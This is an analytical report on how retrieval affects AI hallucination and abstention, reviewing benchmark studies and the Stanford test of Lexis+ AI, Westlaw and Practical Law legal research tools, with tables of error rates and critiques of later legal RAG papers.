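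A product relying on either judge would therefore miss a third to a half of the bad answers. Checking one sentence against one cited passage should be easier than checking a long answer, and newer models may do it better. But a support check will always involve judgment, so it can't match the near certainty of a lookup.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, show that the two kinds of error can occur separately. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis, which found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in the summaries. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated. Google replied that the summaries sometimes draw on several pages.

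### When the documents do not contain the answer

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because the search failed or because the model misused what the search found. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues separated these causes. They call documents sufficient if the text contains enough information to construct a plausible answer to the question. Human experts labelled 115 pairs of questions and documents, chosen to be difficult. For instance, the insufficient documents often mentioned the person or thing in the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched 93% of the experts' labels, so the researchers used it to label larger sets.

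Under this definition, sufficient documents can still be wrong. Joren and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because a working system doesn't know the right answer in advance. The question about room 404 is an unintended example. Rashtchian and Juan count as sufficient a passage that names CERN, the physics laboratory where the Web began, but the story is a popular myth.

The next table gives the results for the 115 pairs. Documents were sufficient for 63 and insufficient for 52. The right-hand column is calculated from the published figures.

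| Model | Wrong, documents sufficient | Wrong, documents insufficient | Abstained, documents insufficient | Wrong, as a share of answers given without sufficient documents (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 35% | 56% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 19% | 73% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% | 40% |

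When the documents didn't contain enough information to answer, every model abstained at least half the time. When they did answer, all except GPT-4o were usually wrong. Claude was the most reliable model with sufficient documents but one of the worst without them, so a test that always supplies the right document would have missed its main weakness.

The models are from 2024, and 52 questions are too few to rank them precisely. In their larger tests, the researchers also skipped a group of questions with false premises, so the study provides little evidence about requests for a case that doesn't exist.

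### Retrieval can reduce abstention

Retrieval is supposed to replace wrong answers with right ones, or with abstentions when the documents don't help. Joren and colleagues found that it also leads models to answer questions they would otherwise have abstained on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 19%, and GPT-4o's only from 34% to 31%. The researchers suggest that having any material may make a model more confident, but they didn't test this explanation.

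Whether fewer abstentions are good or bad depends on whether right or wrong answers replace them. Gemini's 100% came on questions whose answers change over time, which a model should answer only if it has current documents. The researchers published how often a small open model, Mistral 7B, answered correctly, answered wrongly and abstained on the same questions with and without documents.

| Question set | Correct, without → with documents | Wrong | Abstained |
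|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 6.6% → 28.8% | 63.6% → 59.4% | 29.8% → 11.8% |
| HotPotQA | 32.0% → 46.6% | 60.4% → 44.2% | 7.6% → 9.2% |

On MuSiQue, retrieval reduced abstention by 18 percentage points, but wrong answers still fell slightly. On HotPotQA, it reduced wrong answers by about a quarter, and abstention rose a little. Retrieval was therefore an improvement overall for this model, even where it made abstention less common.

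Rashtchian and Juan, two of the researchers on the study, report in their 2025 post that Google's open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no documents and 66.1% wrongly when given insufficient documents. But the second figure covers only questions for which the search didn't find enough information, and those may be harder, so the documents probably didn't cause the whole difference.

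A claimant therefore can't add the errors that abstention removes to those that retrieval removes and present the total as the effect of one safer design. Measuring that effect requires testing the two together.

Training is one way to combine retrieval with abstention, but it worked badly here. Joren and colleagues retrained Mistral on 2,000 questions with documents, after changing a fifth of the answers to "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the retrained model abstained on at most about 2% of questions, down from 11.8%, and wrong answers rose to about 75%. Changing answers only where the documents were insufficient made little difference. However, the training was unstable, and the researchers kept the saved version that gave the most correct answers, which favors guessing.

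A filter did better. The obvious rule would be to abstain whenever the documents are insufficient, but this would throw away many good answers, because the leading models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly in the larger tests. Sometimes a model already knew the answer, and sometimes the documents filled in one missing fact. The researchers instead combined two signals:

1. A separate model labels the documents sufficient or insufficient.
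2. The answering model estimates the chance that its own answer is right.

A simple statistical formula combines the model's confidence and the sufficiency label into a predicted chance of error, and the system withholds an answer when that chance exceeds a threshold. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, accuracy on the questions the system answered was 2% to 10% higher than with a filter that used only the model's confidence. The gain depended on the questions. It was over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotPotQA when the system answered about 70% of the questions, but the sufficiency label added nothing for Gemma on MuSiQue.

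A system can also search again when the documents it finds are insufficient. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product that does this. One component compares the question, the passages found and a draft answer, and lists what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions, but the search finds only the first two, another component writes a new search for terms such as "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions, most of which needed several searches.

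The post doesn't separate the other 9.9% into wrong answers and abstentions, which is the distinction that matters here. More searching also can't find a decision that no court made. At some point the system has to stop and either report that it found no such decision or offer the nearest case it has.

### The same model with and without search

The cleanest way to measure the effect of retrieval is to ask one model the same questions with search on and then off. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in 2025, using public tests that measure the share of factual claims in long answers that are false. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version got 1.1%, 1.4% and 3.7% of claims wrong on three sets of prompts without web browsing, and 0.7%, 0.8% and 1.0% with it. Browsing reduced the error rate by between about a third and three quarters, with the largest reduction on the set where the rate had been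 highest.

The same model did worse in real conversations. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI found that the model got 4.5% of claims wrong and that 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. OpenAI acknowledged when it released GPT-5.2 that error rates per claim are usually far lower than error rates per response.

The hallucination section of OpenAI's more recent *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on safety tests, covers conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, but it does not compare results with and without search. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged error significantly less often. The second measure is unusual because it tests whether a different model would have made a specific past mistake.

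Cheng and colleagues tested fifteen models both from memory and with a search engine. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Correct, from memory → with search | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions answered (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% → 83.8% | 1.4% → 4.4% | 22.4% → 12.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% → 77.7% | 13.3% → 9.1% | 35.7% → 14.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% → 73.2% | 14.0% → 16.9% | 64.5% → 11.8% |
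| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% → 67.9% | 67.6% → 22.5% | 50.4% → 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% → 63.9% | 1.9% → 12.6% | 35.5% → 26.9% |

The questions differed between the two tests, so these changes don't measure the effect of search. The search questions usually required several steps, and the researchers had removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory. Leading models in late 2025 still got about one answer in eight wrong with a search engine available. Abstention was lower on the search questions for eight of the fifteen models and higher for seven.

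The researchers ran Gemini models on one group of search questions with and without search. Accuracy rose from 30% to 38% with search. This 8-point gain is much smaller than most in the table, although these were older models and the questions were hard to search for.

The same project also tested models that were given the right document. An answer counted as accurate only if it addressed the request and the document supported every claim that needed support. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2% of its answers accurate, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5 and 36.2% for OpenAI's o3. The true scores are probably somewhat higher, because the judging models were stricter than people. On the 320 answers with human ratings, the two judging models would have passed about 70% on average, while the human raters passed 79%.

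### Repeating a bad source

Web search gives a model access to falsehoods as well as facts. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false stories in circulation. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated these stories in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

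NewsGuard attributes the rise to a tradeoff in which chatbots with new access to web search stopped declining to answer but began to rely on unreliable pages. The share of responses that corrected the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Of the 31 percentage points that had been refusals, about 17 became repeated falsehoods and 14 became corrections. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to mislead someone than to tell them nothing.

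The audit can't isolate the effect of search. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that during the year companies both gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer requests. The Decoder reports that Perplexity went from correcting every falsehood to repeating almost half. Perplexity had been search-based from the start, so new web access can't explain its decline.

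Each audit also uses only ten false stories. According to Euronews (2025), the testers ask about each one neutrally, then as if it were true, and finally with a prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Results vary widely from month to month. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the combined share of repeated falsehoods and refusals fell from 40% in June to 25% in July. By January 2026, eleven chatbots were repeating more than 28% of the falsehoods, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

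A model that repeats a false story from a real website is not fabricating. The source exists and supports what the model wrote, so the answer would pass both an existence check and a support check. To catch the error, the system would have to judge whether the source is reliable. These audits are therefore good evidence that retrieval can replace one kind of false answer with another, but not that it fails to prevent invented citations.

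A later test was more encouraging. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots with web access 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots corrected the false story about three quarters of the time. Half of the questions assumed that the story was true. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected that premise. The test had no prompts designed to defeat safeguards, so its results aren't comparable with those of the earlier audits.

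Search alone didn't produce this result. Microsoft described the AI summaries in its Bing search engine as grounded in search results, yet they failed to correct the falsehood most of the time. Meta AI attributed one false story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. An existence check would have caught that error only if it looked for the article, not just the magazine.

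A legal tool that searches only court decisions avoids most propaganda and impersonation, but its collection still contains overruled decisions, dissenting opinions and summaries of losing arguments. These are all real, and they are easy to cite for the wrong point.

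## What did the first controlled test of legal research tools find?

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. In late 2023 and early 2024, both began selling chatbots that answer from the companies' own legal databases, and both told lawyers that this dealt with hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives said retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Neither company had published test results.

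Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They queried the products between March and May 2024 and released a first version of the study that May, so their figures describe the products on sale at that time.

### The questions and the grading

The researchers tested three retrieval tools. Lexis+ AI searches LexisNexis's whole collection, including cases, statutes and regulations. AI-Assisted Research on Westlaw, from Thomson Reuters, does much the same with Westlaw's collection. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only how-to guides and similar material written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 with no retrieval.

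There were 202 questions in four groups:

- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions and requests to state a well-known rule, such as the four factors of fair use
- 70 on law that varies by place or has recently changed
- 22 false-premise questions
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers preregistered the questions, which means they filed them with an outside registry before running them. This kept them from choosing questions after seeing which ones the products got wrong. They later reworded a few, but excluding those lowers each product's hallucination rate by only 1 to 4 percentage points.

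People with legal training graded every answer by hand, first for whether it was correct and then for whether its citations supported it. The table applies these rules to the researchers' own example, a question about whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The Supreme Court recognized that right in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. *Miranda v. Arizona* is about police questioning.

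| Answer | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda* | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

One false statement, even a trivial one, made the whole answer incorrect. A true but incomplete answer still counted as correct. To check the grading, a fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed on 85% of them. That is good agreement for legal questions, but it means about one grade in seven depended on the grader.

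### The results

The next table is calculated from the counts that Magesh and colleagues published. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated, as a share of all 202 | Hallucinated, as a share of answers not incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%; 12–23%) | 21% (15–27%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%; 27–39%) | 44% (36–52%) |
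| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%; 12–23%) | 46% (35–57%) |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%; 36–50%) | 47% (40–54%) |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, 17%, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Practical Law's rate was low because it left most questions unanswered. The right-hand column counts only the questions each tool answered, and on those Practical Law was wrong or misgrounded almost half the time, about as often as GPT-4.

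That column slightly overstates risk because "incomplete" covers correct answers without citations as well as refusals. The published counts don't separate the two, but the true figure for Lexis must be between 17% and 21%.

Westlaw hallucinated less often than GPT-4 over all 202 questions, but it also gave fewer accurate answers, 85 compared with 98. If GPT-4 had withheld 34 more answers at random, giving it as many incomplete answers as Westlaw, its results would have been nearly the same, with about 71 hallucinated answers and 80 accurate ones compared with Westlaw's 66 and 85. Magesh and colleagues likewise found that the answers Westlaw and Practical Law gave were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Lexis was clearly better than GPT-4 by either measure.

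### Results by type of question

| Type of question | Number | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 16 (20%) | 27 (34%) | 11 (14%) | 34 (43%) |
| Varies by place or time | 70 | 13 (19%) | 29 (41%) | 18 (26%) | 34 (49%) |
| False premise | 22 | 4 (18%) | 5 (23%) | 1 (5%) | 2 (9%) |
| Simple facts | 30 | 1 (3%) | 5 (17%) | 4 (13%) | 17 (57%) |

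Each cell gives the number of hallucinated answers. The largest improvement over GPT-4 was on simple facts, but much of it came from the legal tools not answering. When asked who wrote the majority opinion in ten obscure cases, GPT-4 was wrong nine times. Lexis and Westlaw gave no wrong answers, but seven of Lexis's answers and nine of Westlaw's were incomplete. That is still an improvement for a user who might otherwise have relied on a wrong name.

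The false-premise questions are the most relevant to a lawyer looking for a decision that no court made. Ten of them asked for a case from a particular state that held the opposite of what a court there had held. One, for example, asked for a Colorado case allowing people who represent themselves to recover attorney's fees. Another ten asked for something absurd, such as a case in which a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. The last two were about a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten.

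For these questions only, the graders counted a reply that no relevant authority could be found as correct. GPT-4 gave acceptable answers to 20 of the 22, and Lexis and Westlaw to 16 each. Practical Law gave only one, but 20 of its other answers were incomplete, so it also seldom misled users. With so few questions, GPT-4's lead over Lexis and Westlaw could be due to chance. Still, the results show no sign that retrieval made the products better at recognizing that a requested case does not exist. On the ten requests for a case holding the opposite of the law, GPT-4 and Lexis each hallucinated twice and Westlaw three times.

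### Two errors, step by step

Asked for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real decision from a federal court in Virginia. Magesh and colleagues think the search retrieved the case because the plaintiff, William Luther, shares the judge's first name and the word "judge" appears nine times in the short opinion. The model then made a second error when it wrote its answer. Its summary mentioned an appeal from a decision by a Judge Ellis, which should have cast doubt on Wilgarten's authorship, but the model still credited Wilgarten. A third judge wrote the opinion. Because the case is real, checking only that it exists would not have caught the error.

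In the second example, Westlaw's tool retrieved the right passage but attributed a party's statement to the court. The passage came from *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life. The tool stated that the court had recognized players' full intellectual property rights in what they created, but in the relevant sentence, the court was reporting that Linden, the company being sued, had announced that it would recognize those rights.

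The researchers could see which documents each tool retrieved, but not which passages the model received, so they could make an informed guess about the cause of each error. The table shows the share of each product's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have more than one cause.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
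| The source did not apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Converted into numbers of answers, these shares mean that poor searching contributed to about 16 of Lexis's errors and 13 of Westlaw's, and inapplicable sources to about 13 and 15, respectively. Faulty reading or reasoning contributed to about 10 of Lexis's errors but about 40 of Westlaw's. Westlaw's higher error rate therefore came mostly from how the model used the documents, and a better search engine would have left most of those errors in place.

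Length explains part of the gap. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to include a false statement. If every 100 words were equally likely to contain an error, lengthening Lexis's answers to 350 words would raise the share of its completed answers with errors from 21% to about 31%, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made some errors harder to catch. The tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had flagged as bad law. In one answer, a sentence about the powers of courts of equity matched a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The sentence had no citation that could have alerted the reader. If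 they are right, the safeguard should have removed the statement along with the citation.

### The first version and the Westlaw retest

The version of the study released in May 2024 did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Practical Law was the only Thomson Reuters product tested, and critics called the comparison with Lexis unfair. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), the researchers had asked for access to the Westlaw tool three times and Thomson Reuters had refused. The researchers also quoted the "nearly zero" remark to criticize it, although it was about the Westlaw tool, which they had not tested.

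Thomson Reuters objected in *AI on Trial* that Practical Law was never meant for researching cases and statutes, and was designed to decline questions its guides didn't cover. This is a fair explanation for the tool's 128 incomplete answers, but it doesn't explain why 34 of the other 74 were wrong or misgrounded, since a tool designed to decline such questions should have declined those too.

Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, gave critics a good example. Practical Law had accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell* and explained her supposed dissent in terms of copyright law. LawNext reports that Lambert asked the Westlaw tool the same question, and it correctly replied that she had not dissented. But Lambert also thought the companies had promised too much. In Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), he said that retrieval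 is only a partial solution and that the products' errors are convincing enough to fool good attorneys.

Critics rightly objected that the first version had tested the wrong product, Practical Law. Thomson Reuters then provided access to the Westlaw tool, and the researchers ran all 202 questions on it. Its hallucination rate was nearly twice that of Practical Law.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, also objected, telling LawNext that the researchers had never contacted the company, that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that it had released an improved version in late April, after the tests. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover the newer version. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for the same reason. The study is a poor guide to what these products do now, but the age of its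 figures is an advantage when assessing a claim about a product sold in 2024.

### Whether hard questions inflated the rates

After the retest, Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, which used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study found more errors because it included types of question that the company "very rarely or never" sees.

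Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions are not a sample of what lawyers ask. They chose difficult material partly because research matters most where the law is unsettled, and partly to test claims that the problem was solved. They do not present 17% or 33% as the error rate in everyday use. Only the companies know what their customers ask, and Dahn's reply included no questions or answers that an outsider could check.

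The published counts allow a partial test of Dahn's explanation. Some of the questions do look unusual, namely those with false premises, those about simple facts, ten that began with irrelevant text, and twenty about how one Supreme Court case had treated another. Leaving out these 82 questions leaves 120 on bar exam problems, basic rules and doctrines, Supreme Court issues, disagreements between federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, and local court rules. Westlaw hallucinated on 48 of the 120, or 40%, which is worse than its overall rate, while the Lexis rate stayed at 17%.

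The twenty requests to state an established rule are even harder to reconcile with Dahn's explanation. They include the question about fair use and are about as ordinary as legal research questions get, yet Westlaw hallucinated on nine of them, GPT-4 on one and Lexis on none. Strange questions therefore don't explain Westlaw's poor results in this test. The company's figure could still be right for its own sample, because customers may ask easier questions or phrase them differently.

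Strict grading is another possible explanation, but it had little effect. On ten questions that asked for a citation in the standard legal format, the graders marked an answer incorrect if the year was off by one or the court was missing. Most people would not call a missing court a hallucination. Dropping those ten questions lowers Westlaw's rate only from 33% to 32%.

*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, 2024) reports that customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions to the Westlaw tool by August 2024. If 90% of the answers were accurate, which is the company's own figure, about 150,000 were not.

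### Misdescribed cases and invented ones

The dispute is partly about what the companies had promised. LexisNexis promised that its *linked* citations were free of hallucination, meaning each link leads to a real document. Pfeifer said that when the product can't validate a citation, it displays the citation without a link. LexisNexis' *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* says that the promise is "not perfection". Dahn's "nearly zero" remark was similarly narrow, since in context it referred to made-up cases and statutes.

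Magesh and colleagues reply that a promise this narrow is worth little, because a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would satisfy it. They also think a misdescribed case may be more dangerous than an invented one, because only someone who reads the case will notice the error.

Dahn accepts much of this and prefers the word "errors" to "hallucinations", because customers care at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question as about invented ones. But Dahn rates the harm from a wrong reference as low when the answer is right, since anyone who reads the cited case will notice. The two sides agree that only reading the case reveals the error, but disagree about how safe that makes the product. Dahn's view depends on lawyers reading the cases, and they have a reason not to when they are using a tool that saves hours of work.

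Counting both kinds of error together is sensible for judging research tools, but less useful to someone harmed by an invented case, because the study gives no separate figure for how often the tools invent cases. None of the errors it describes under the heading "Fabrications" is an invented case. The closest is a Westlaw answer citing a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that makes certain deadlines jurisdictional, meaning that a court cannot extend them. The rules are real but contain no such paragraph. The claim seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the tool had retrieved. The researchers also cite a user's report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases dated 2025, so the tools may still invent some citations.

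Most of the errors counted in the 17% and 33% figures may have involved real sources, so an AI company can't use those figures to argue that retrieval would have failed to stop an invented citation. A claimant also can't use the study to show that retrieval eliminates invented citations.

### What the comparison with GPT-4 can show

The legal products differed from GPT-4 in several ways besides retrieval, so the fall from GPT-4's 43% to 17% for Lexis and 33% for Westlaw doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

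Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, though the company has published few details and may have used a different version of the model. Lexis has disclosed even less about its tool. Pfeifer told LawNext that Lexis's system also interprets the user's request, ranks sources and checks citations against the company's citator, and that the company tunes its model with hundreds of thousands of expert-rated answers. Any of these could have lowered the error rate.

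The instructions differed too. The researchers told GPT-4 to answer precisely, cite cases and not hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so that its answers would be comparable with those of the legal tools, which cite sources and make definite statements. This also discouraged GPT-4 from abstaining, and only 17 of its 202 answers were incomplete. If told to admit ignorance, it would probably have made fewer errors but also given fewer correct answers. The 43% is therefore the rate for a chatbot that was pushed to answer. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) notes that an earlier study by several of the same researchers found rates of 58% to 82% for general chatbots on a different set of legal questions.

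The comparison still helps a claimant by showing that, in spring 2024, a company could build a legal research tool much more reliable than GPT-4. Given the same questions, Lexis+ AI answered a third more questions accurately than GPT-4 and hallucinated on well under half as many. Because the test covered Lexis+ AI as a whole product, it doesn't show how much of the improvement OpenAI would have obtained by adding retrieval to ChatGPT.

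Pfeifer objected that the study seemed to treat retrieval systems as interchangeable, and the study's own figures support the objection. Two products that both searched large collections of real law differed by a factor of two in how often they hallucinated, and on these questions Westlaw's answers were hardly more reliable than those of a chatbot with no documents. A claimant who proposes retrieval as the safer design would therefore have to specify the search method, the model and the checks that follow.

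## What have later tests of legal tools found?

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared eight research systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models. The search methods were keyword matching and vector comparison. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5 and two older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each system answered 317 questions, 149 in English on the GDPR (the European Union's data protection regulation) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code.

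### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A program split each answer into claims, meaning single factual statements. It counted a claim as a hallucination if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it. Keyword search with GPT-5 did best overall:

| Law | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with at least one unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
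| Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The last two columns differ so much because a long answer has many chances to go wrong. If each of n claims has a chance c of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

This gives about 24% for the GDPR and 9% for the civil code, close to the actual figures. The actual GDPR figure is slightly lower than predicted because errors clustered, with half of the 30 affected answers containing two or more. The 20% rate applies to a lawyer who copies a whole answer into a brief, and the 1.5% rate to one who needs a single sentence.

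Answer length doesn't explain the worst results. Llama wrote shorter answers than GPT-5, but 48.3% of its GDPR answers with vector search and 45.8% of its civil code answers with keyword search contained an unsupported claim.

The count also leaves out errors that the Stanford graders would have caught, because a claim passes if any retrieved passage supports it, even one that doesn't apply to the question. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), by the same researchers, introduced the 317 questions and breaks down the best system's GDPR claims. The reference answers supported 49.6% of them and retrieved passages supported another 48.9%, leaving the 1.5% supported by neither. Much of the 48.9% may be true detail that the reference answers omitted, but the method can't distinguish it from misapplied law.

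Das and colleagues also report a stricter count, which includes only claims that the evidence contradicts. By this count, 10.7% of the best system's GDPR answers and 16.6% of its civil code answers contained an error. The civil code figure is twice the 8.3% in the table, which should be impossible because every contradicted claim is also an unsupported one. The same problem occurred in five of the sixteen combinations of system and law.

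One likely reason is that the checking program is bad at recognizing contradictions. Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's. The program found one of the seven contradicted GDPR claims and wrongly flagged almost 40 others. On the civil code, it found 8 of 24 and wrongly flagged about 25. The stricter count is therefore close to useless. The looser count is only approximate, because about a third of the program's "unsupported" labels on GDPR claims were wrong, as were almost half of those on the civil code.

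### Questions written by an expert

GPT-4 wrote the 317 questions and their reference answers, and one legal expert reviewed them. To see whether the results applied elsewhere, the researchers had another expert write 142 new questions and tested six of the systems on them. The table shows the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, first for the GDPR and then for the civil code.

| System | Original questions | Expert's questions | Expert's false-premise questions |
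|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | 20.1%, 8.3% | 22.5%, 33.8% | 30.8%, 32.3% |
| Vector search, GPT-5 | 36.2%, 22.0% | 18.3%, 25.4% | 23.1%, 38.7% |
| Keyword search, GPT-4 | 30.9%, 15.5% | 18.3%, 9.9% | 23.1%, 9.7% |
| Vector search, GPT-4 | 20.1%, 9.5% | 4.2%, 8.5% | 11.5%, 6.5% |
| Keyword search, Llama | 29.5%, 45.8% | 42.3%, 40.8% | 53.9%, 41.9% |
| Vector search, Llama | 48.3%, 32.1% | 25.4%, 33.8% | 30.8%, 54.8% |

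Llama generally did worst, which supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of the systems was consistent, but the best system changed between the two sets of questions. Keyword search with GPT-5 had the lowest error rate on the original civil code questions. On the expert's new questions, GPT-4 with vector search did best, and keyword search with GPT-5 made errors as often as Llama with vector search.

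The false-premise results changed even more. The original set had only 13 such questions, and the best system made no errors on them. It made errors on nearly a third of the expert's false-premise questions. One false-premise question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. Many systems described the requirement as if it existed.

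On the GDPR, the same system made unsupported claims in 15.6% of its answers to the expert's general research questions, about half its rate on false-premise questions. On the civil code, however, the two rates were almost the same.

The registry question resembles the lawyer's request for a decision that no court made. But these systems searched two pieces of legislation and no court decisions, so the test can't show how often they would invent a case. It also can't show how many errors retrieval prevents, because all eight systems used it.

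### Retrieval switched on and off

Dantart (2026) reports such a comparison in *Reliability by design*, with results that a claimant would want to cite. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, each completed 75 drafting tasks in Spanish law, such as writing a ground of appeal. Each model did every task three times, once from memory, once with basic retrieval and once with an optimized system, for a total of 2,700 answers.

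The optimized system combined several kinds of search, and a second model reordered the results. Dantart had trained its search model on more than 2.5 million examples from Spanish law. The answering model first had to extract the key claims from the sources, then write only sentences that those claims supported. Two experienced lawyers marked each answer without knowing which system had produced it. They counted a citation as false if the source didn't exist, the details were wrong, or it was irrelevant to the argument.

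| System | False citations, as a share of all citations | Invented facts, as a share of all facts stated |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26.8% | 15.6% |
| Basic retrieval | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| Optimized retrieval | 0.046% | 0.03% |

In Dantart's classification of the false citations, invented authorities made up 48.1% without retrieval and 2.5% with basic retrieval. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table suggests that retrieval reduced invented citations from about 13% of all citations to 0.2%, but misgrounded citations only from 6.5% to 6.2%. It is plausible that retrieval almost eliminates invented citations but barely reduces misgrounded ones.

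But the paper has too many inconsistencies to rely on. Dantart gives the error rate without retrieval as 26.8% in the results, 31.9% in the discussion and over 30% in the abstract. The abstract also says that basic retrieval reduced errors by a factor of over 100, but the table shows a factor of about three. For the optimized system, the twelve models' rates range from 0.11% to 0.19%, so they can't average 0.046%. The limitations section says that techniques such as sophisticated reordering of results and self-critique "have not been explored", although they are central to the optimized system.

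The results for single tasks are also hard to believe. Each model answered each task once per system, and GPT-5.2's worst answer with the optimized system had a false-citation rate of 1.1%. Even with only one false citation, that answer would need about 90 citations to have so low a rate, which would be extraordinary for a ground of appeal. The table's caption describes these figures as having "simulated empirical variability", so it is unclear which numbers Dantart measured.

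Dantart has a commercial interest in the conclusion that lawyers need specialized retrieval tools. Iaquinta's *Legal AI made in Spain* names Dantart as a founder of Little John, which makes AI tools for Spanish lawyers. Dantart signed an earlier report, *Inteligencia artificial jurídica y el desafío de la veracidad* (2025), as the company's chief information officer. The 2026 paper gives a different affiliation, and its ethics statement doesn't mention Little John. A founder can do honest research, but a court should not accept the 0.046% figure without seeing the underlying answers.

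A smaller experiment gives more modest and more believable results. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had three older models write answers to 21 exam questions, with and without the text of the relevant statutes. A law graduate checked every reference to a statute or court decision. With the statutes, the share of false references fell from 30.8% to 22.8% for OpenAI's o3, from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o and from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

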